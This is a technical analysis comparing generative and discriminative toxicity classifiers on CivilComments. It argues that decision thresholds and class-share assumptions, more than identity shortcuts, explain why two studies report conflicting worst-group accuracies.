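Kasa and colleagues found that generative classifiers had lower worst-group accuracy than discriminative ones on the real comments in CivilComments, as they had on synthetic data. Li and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how readily each classifier labels comments toxic, which affects worst-group accuracy even when a classifier uses no shortcut.

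### Scoring a text under each class

Li and colleagues' text classifier is an autoregressive language model in which a token for the class replaces the token that normally opens a text. The other tokens are words or parts of words. To classify a new text of n tokens, the model reads the text once after each class token and adds up the log-probabilities:

log p(x | y) = log p(x₁ | y) + log p(x₂ | x₁, y) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, y).

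The classifier picks the class with the highest sum. With two classes, this takes two network evaluations, compared with 200 for the diffusion classifier on Waterbirds. The table shows the calculation for the comment "what a clown", using invented probabilities.

| Word | Probability after "toxic" token | Probability after "not toxic" token | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.020 | 0.030 | −0.41 |
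| a | 0.100 | 0.120 | −0.18 |
| clown | 0.010 | 0.001 | +2.30 |
| Whole comment | 0.000020 | 0.0000036 | +1.71 |

The comment is 5.6 times as probable after the "toxic" token, so the classifier predicts "toxic". This comparison treats the two classes as equally common. If only 11.4% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule adds ln(0.114/0.886), or −2.05, to the log-odds. This lowers the log-odds to −0.34, and the prediction changes to "not toxic". Li and colleagues leave the class shares out of their descriptions of both the text and image classifiers.

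### CivilComments

Koh and colleagues adapted CivilComments from a collection of comments on online articles. The adapted dataset has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was toxic and which identities it mentioned. About 11% of the comments are toxic.

The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. They describe the people a comment mentions, not its author. Some identities appear more often in toxic comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments about those people.

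Each identity gives two groups, the toxic comments and the harmless comments that mention it. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of these 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Koh and colleagues split the groups by label because a classifier could have similar accuracy on two identities while wrongly flagging many harmless comments about one and missing many toxic comments about the other. But with this split, a classifier that rarely predicts "toxic" will score badly on all eight toxic groups, even if identity has no effect on its predictions.

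Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with ERM. It reached an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Koh and colleagues averaged these results over five runs because some groups are small. ERM's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across runs.

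### Opposite rankings

Li and colleagues' discriminative baselines use DistilBERT's architecture but start from random weights.

| Classifier | In distribution | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| LfF | 87.9 | 49.4 |
| JTT | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Class-balanced training (RWY/DFR) | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Generative classifier | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier has the highest worst-group accuracy, but its 3.3-point lead over class-balanced training is smaller than the standard deviation Koh and colleagues found across identical ERM runs.

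Kasa and colleagues compared BERT, a discriminative encoder that reads the whole comment at once, with three other models. The first is a generative classifier built on GPT-2, with the class token before the comment. The second puts the class token after the comment, so GPT-2 predicts the label after reading the text. The third is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and classifies by filling in a hidden label. The researchers call the second and third models "pseudo-generative" because both are trained to model the text but classify with a single prediction of the label. By the definitions used so far, both are discriminative classifiers with an additional generative training objective.

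Each cell below gives accuracy and then worst-group accuracy. The first three sizes are models trained from scratch.

| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| Generative GPT-2 | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2 | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
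| Pseudo-generative masked model | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

BERT beats the generative classifier on both measures at every size. Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed, so the 5.5-point gap in worst-group accuracy at 120.4 million parameters could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 16-point gap at 30.3 million parameters and the 12-point gap for the pretrained models.

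Size and architecture do not explain why the two studies disagree about generative classifiers. Both used autoregressive transformers with the class token at the start, and Li and colleagues' 42-million-parameter model falls between two of the sizes that Kasa and colleagues tested. The groups may differ slightly, because Kasa and colleagues list "jewish" where Koh and colleagues list "other religions" as an identity. Comparing worst-group scores across the studies is therefore risky, but this difference should not reverse the ranking within either study.

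### A model that never answers "toxic"

The smallest generative model has an accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A classifier that labels every comment "not toxic" would get the same result if 11.4% of comments are toxic, because it would be right on every harmless comment and wrong on every comment in the eight toxic groups.

The third score that Kasa and colleagues report, weighted F1, confirms this. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are correct. The weighted version averages the two classes' scores by class size. If a share q of the comments is harmless, always answering "not toxic" gives a weighted F1 of

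q · 2q / (1 + q).

For q = 0.8864 this is 0.833, exactly the score of the smallest generative model.

The small masked model has the same three scores, so the failure is not specific to modeling p(x | y). These models have a single layer. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team, found that one-layer models of nearly every kind learned almost nothing on nine other text datasets. Only the discriminative encoder kept improving with more data. With 12 layers, the autoregressive and diffusion text classifiers beat the encoder when there were few training examples. That paper doesn't report accuracy by group. Li and colleagues' study and the 2026 paper appear to be the only two that report it for generative text classifiers.

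The result is strange because Kasa and colleagues say their classifier assumes equal class shares. If the model had learned anything about toxic comments, they should on average be more probable after the "toxic" token than after the other label. Either the model had fitted the toxic class badly, or the class shares did affect its decisions.

### How the threshold moves both scores

A hypothetical classifier shows how much the results depend on the threshold. It gives each comment a toxicity score and labels the comment toxic if the score exceeds the threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless comments and 2 for toxic ones, regardless of which identities the comments mention. As in CivilComments, 11.4% of the comments are toxic.

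| Threshold | Accuracy on toxic comments | Accuracy on harmless comments | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.9 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 30.9 |
| 2.0 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| 1.5 | 69.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 |

Average accuracy peaks near a threshold of 2.0, which is close to what the true class shares imply. Assuming equal class shares gives a threshold of 1.0, which lowers average accuracy by 8 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 34 points. At the peak, the classifier scores 92.3% on average and 50.0% on the worst group, not far from the 92.2% and 56.0% of Koh and colleagues' ERM model. Low worst-group accuracy on CivilComments therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier uses identity as a shortcut.

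The average is also nearly flat around its peak. Moving the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 changes the average by less than a point but raises worst-group accuracy by 19 points. This may explain another conflict between the studies. Li and colleagues' model with the class token at the end scored 91.7% in distribution and 35.4% on the worst group, while the largest model that Kasa and colleagues trained from scratch scored 92.1% and 54.0%.

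Real classifiers respond the same way. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiplied a trained network's score for each class by a constant specific to that class, then picked the class with the highest scaled score. With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold. They chose the constants on validation data with group labels and did not retrain the network.

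On CivilComments, a new threshold raised the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained DistilBERT trained with ERM from 54.5% to 65.5%. Group DRO led ERM by 13.2 points before the adjustment and by 3.3 points after both were adjusted. In Li and colleagues' results, the generative classifier beat ERM by 8.1 points, less than the 11.0 points that ERM gained here from the new threshold. But their ERM model was not pretrained and might gain less from the adjustment.

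Class-balanced training does not remove this objection. It should move the threshold to where it would be if the classes were equally common, but Li and colleagues' class-balanced model still had an accuracy of 90.1%, almost the same as ERM. Such reweighting should have little effect on a network that fits all its training comments. The generative classifier, with an accuracy of 79.8%, was at a very different operating point.

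### Reading the two results together

The accuracies that Li and colleagues report for CivilComments appear to be ordinary rather than class-balanced. Their ERM model's 90.6% would be implausibly high as a class-balanced accuracy, since Seo and Han's pretrained ERM model averaged only 75.0% across groups. If so, the generative classifier misclassified 20.2% of comments. Missed toxic comments can account for at most 11.4 of those percentage points, so at least 8.8% of all comments were non-toxic comments wrongly flagged as toxic.

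Kasa and colleagues' generative classifier labeled comments "toxic" much less often. Accuracy and weighted F1 together determine how many toxic comments a model correctly flags and how many harmless ones it wrongly flags. The table gives both figures, calculated from the published scores, for the models with 120.4 million parameters. Rounding in those scores makes the share of toxic comments correctly flagged uncertain by two or three percentage points.

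| Model | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative GPT-2 | 42% | 3.9% | 36.7 |
| BERT | 50% | 2.8% | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2 | 60% | 3.8% | 54.0 |

For each model, worst-group accuracy is six to eight points below the share of toxic comments it detects, so the worst group is almost certainly a toxic one. Relative to that share, the generative model does no worse on this group than BERT does. Its worst-group accuracy is lower mostly because it detects fewer toxic comments overall.

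A different threshold can't fully explain that weakness, because the generative model catches fewer toxic comments than BERT while flagging more harmless ones. It also catches far fewer than the pseudo-generative model at almost the same false positive rate. It is a weaker toxicity classifier, but that is a different fault from relying on a shortcut.

The threshold may still explain most of the difference between the two generative classifiers. Suppose the scores of Kasa and colleagues' generative model follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the invented example. Lowering its threshold until accuracy falls to 79.8% would make it catch about 76% of toxic comments and flag about 20% of harmless ones. Li and colleagues' classifier could therefore have been about as good as Kasa and colleagues', but with a lower threshold.

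How the model treats class shares could produce such a difference. Under the same assumption, it would flag about 22% of harmless comments with equal shares and about 2% with the true shares. It actually flagged 3.9%, which is closer to the result with true shares. Kasa and colleagues state that they assume equal shares, but the sum in their formula starts with the label token. If their code does the same, that token's probability brings the class shares back into the calculation.

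Model selection has a similar effect. Li and colleagues chose models by class-balanced accuracy, while Kasa and colleagues chose checkpoints by weighted F1. A classifier that catches 76% of toxic comments and flags 20% of harmless ones has a class-balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 50% for one that never answers "toxic". But its weighted F1 is about 0.83, slightly below that of the classifier that never answers "toxic", so Kasa and colleagues' rule would have selected the latter over a model like Li and colleagues'.

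Li and colleagues' classifier still isn't free of shortcuts. If it caught about 76% of toxic comments and passed 80% of harmless ones, its worst-group accuracy of 61.4% means that, for at least one identity group, its accuracy was 15 to 19 points lower than for all comments with the same label.

### Reviews in Gen Z and Shakespearean style

Kasa and colleagues also built a test in which they controlled the shortcut. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Each sentence was rewritten in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing its sentiment. In the most biased training set, 90% of positive sentences were in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. For the test set, they assigned styles at random.

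With this 90/10 split, the generative GPT-2 classifier's worst-group accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. The threshold problem from CivilComments is less serious here because neither sentiment is rare. A bias toward one sentiment could still lower worst-group accuracy, since it would help one of the two minority groups and hurt the other. The accuracies for both minority groups would show whether this happened, but Kasa and colleagues report only the lowest accuracy across all groups.

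The generative model also did worse than BERT when styles were split 50/50 in training and carried no information about sentiment, so part of the gap must come from its being a weaker classifier overall. The rest is most likely due to shortcut reliance, since the gap widened steadily as the correlation grew.

Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, but this figure can't come from the randomized test set. If the four groups are about equally large, a classifier that gets almost every example in one group wrong scores at most about 75%. The figure probably comes from data with the same correlation as the training set, where judging by style alone would score exactly 90%.

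An exact model would also use style, but a Shakespearean review should shift its log-odds toward "negative" by only ln 9, or about 2.2, regardless of length. After the first "thee" or "doth" reveals the style, later ones should add nothing, because the model already assigns high probability to Shakespearean English under either label.

A generative classifier that is slow to pick up the style from context will keep counting it as evidence with each later word. If each of ten later words is 20% more probable after the "negative" token, the style's total contribution grows from 2.2 to 4.0, and the odds rise from 9:1 to 56:1. A model that predicts the label after the text can learn to discount this repetition, because its label loss penalizes overconfident answers. This could be one reason the pseudo-generative models did better on CivilComments, though Kasa and colleagues did not test it.

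### Separating the threshold from the shortcut

A useful comparison would vary each classifier's threshold and plot worst-group accuracy against average accuracy. Seo and Han summarize such a curve by its robust coverage, the area under the best combinations of the two accuracies. If the generative classifier's curve lay above the discriminative classifier's, its advantage would not depend on the threshold. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kasa and colleagues report these curves, although both could compute them from their existing models.

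A higher curve could still mean only that one model detects toxicity better. To show that it relies less on identity, one would have to change the identity mention, keep the rest of the comment the same, and measure how much the log-odds change. This measurement doesn't depend on the threshold.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) ran a test of this kind on discriminative models. One language model proposed surface patterns that might predict the label, and statistical tests kept those that did. Another language model rewrote comments to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and *UNMASK* measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. It confirmed ten patterns for both BERT and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT. Six of the ten contained identity words. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the effect measured for each pattern is an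 upper limit.

They then used the patterns in place of identity labels to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The new worst-group accuracy is about ten points above that of Li and colleagues' generative classifier, but BERT has the benefit of pretraining.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their shortcut patterns in a method that trains the classifier alongside a model that sees only those patterns. Replacing simpler patterns with theirs raised accuracy on all eight harmless groups and lowered it on all eight toxic ones, while the average over the 16 groups changed by less than a point. They interpret this as a weaker link between identity and toxicity. A higher threshold for labeling a comment toxic would produce the same changes, but it would also reduce false alarms on comments that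 mention no identity. Those comments are not in any of the 16 groups, so accuracy by group is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

For generative classifiers, the editing test is easiest to run in the style experiment, because each review can be written in both styles. Changing the style should move the log-odds by 4.4, from 2.2 in one direction to 2.2 in the other. If the log-odds moved much more in the generative model than in BERT, that would show that the generative model relies on the shortcut more than the training data justify.
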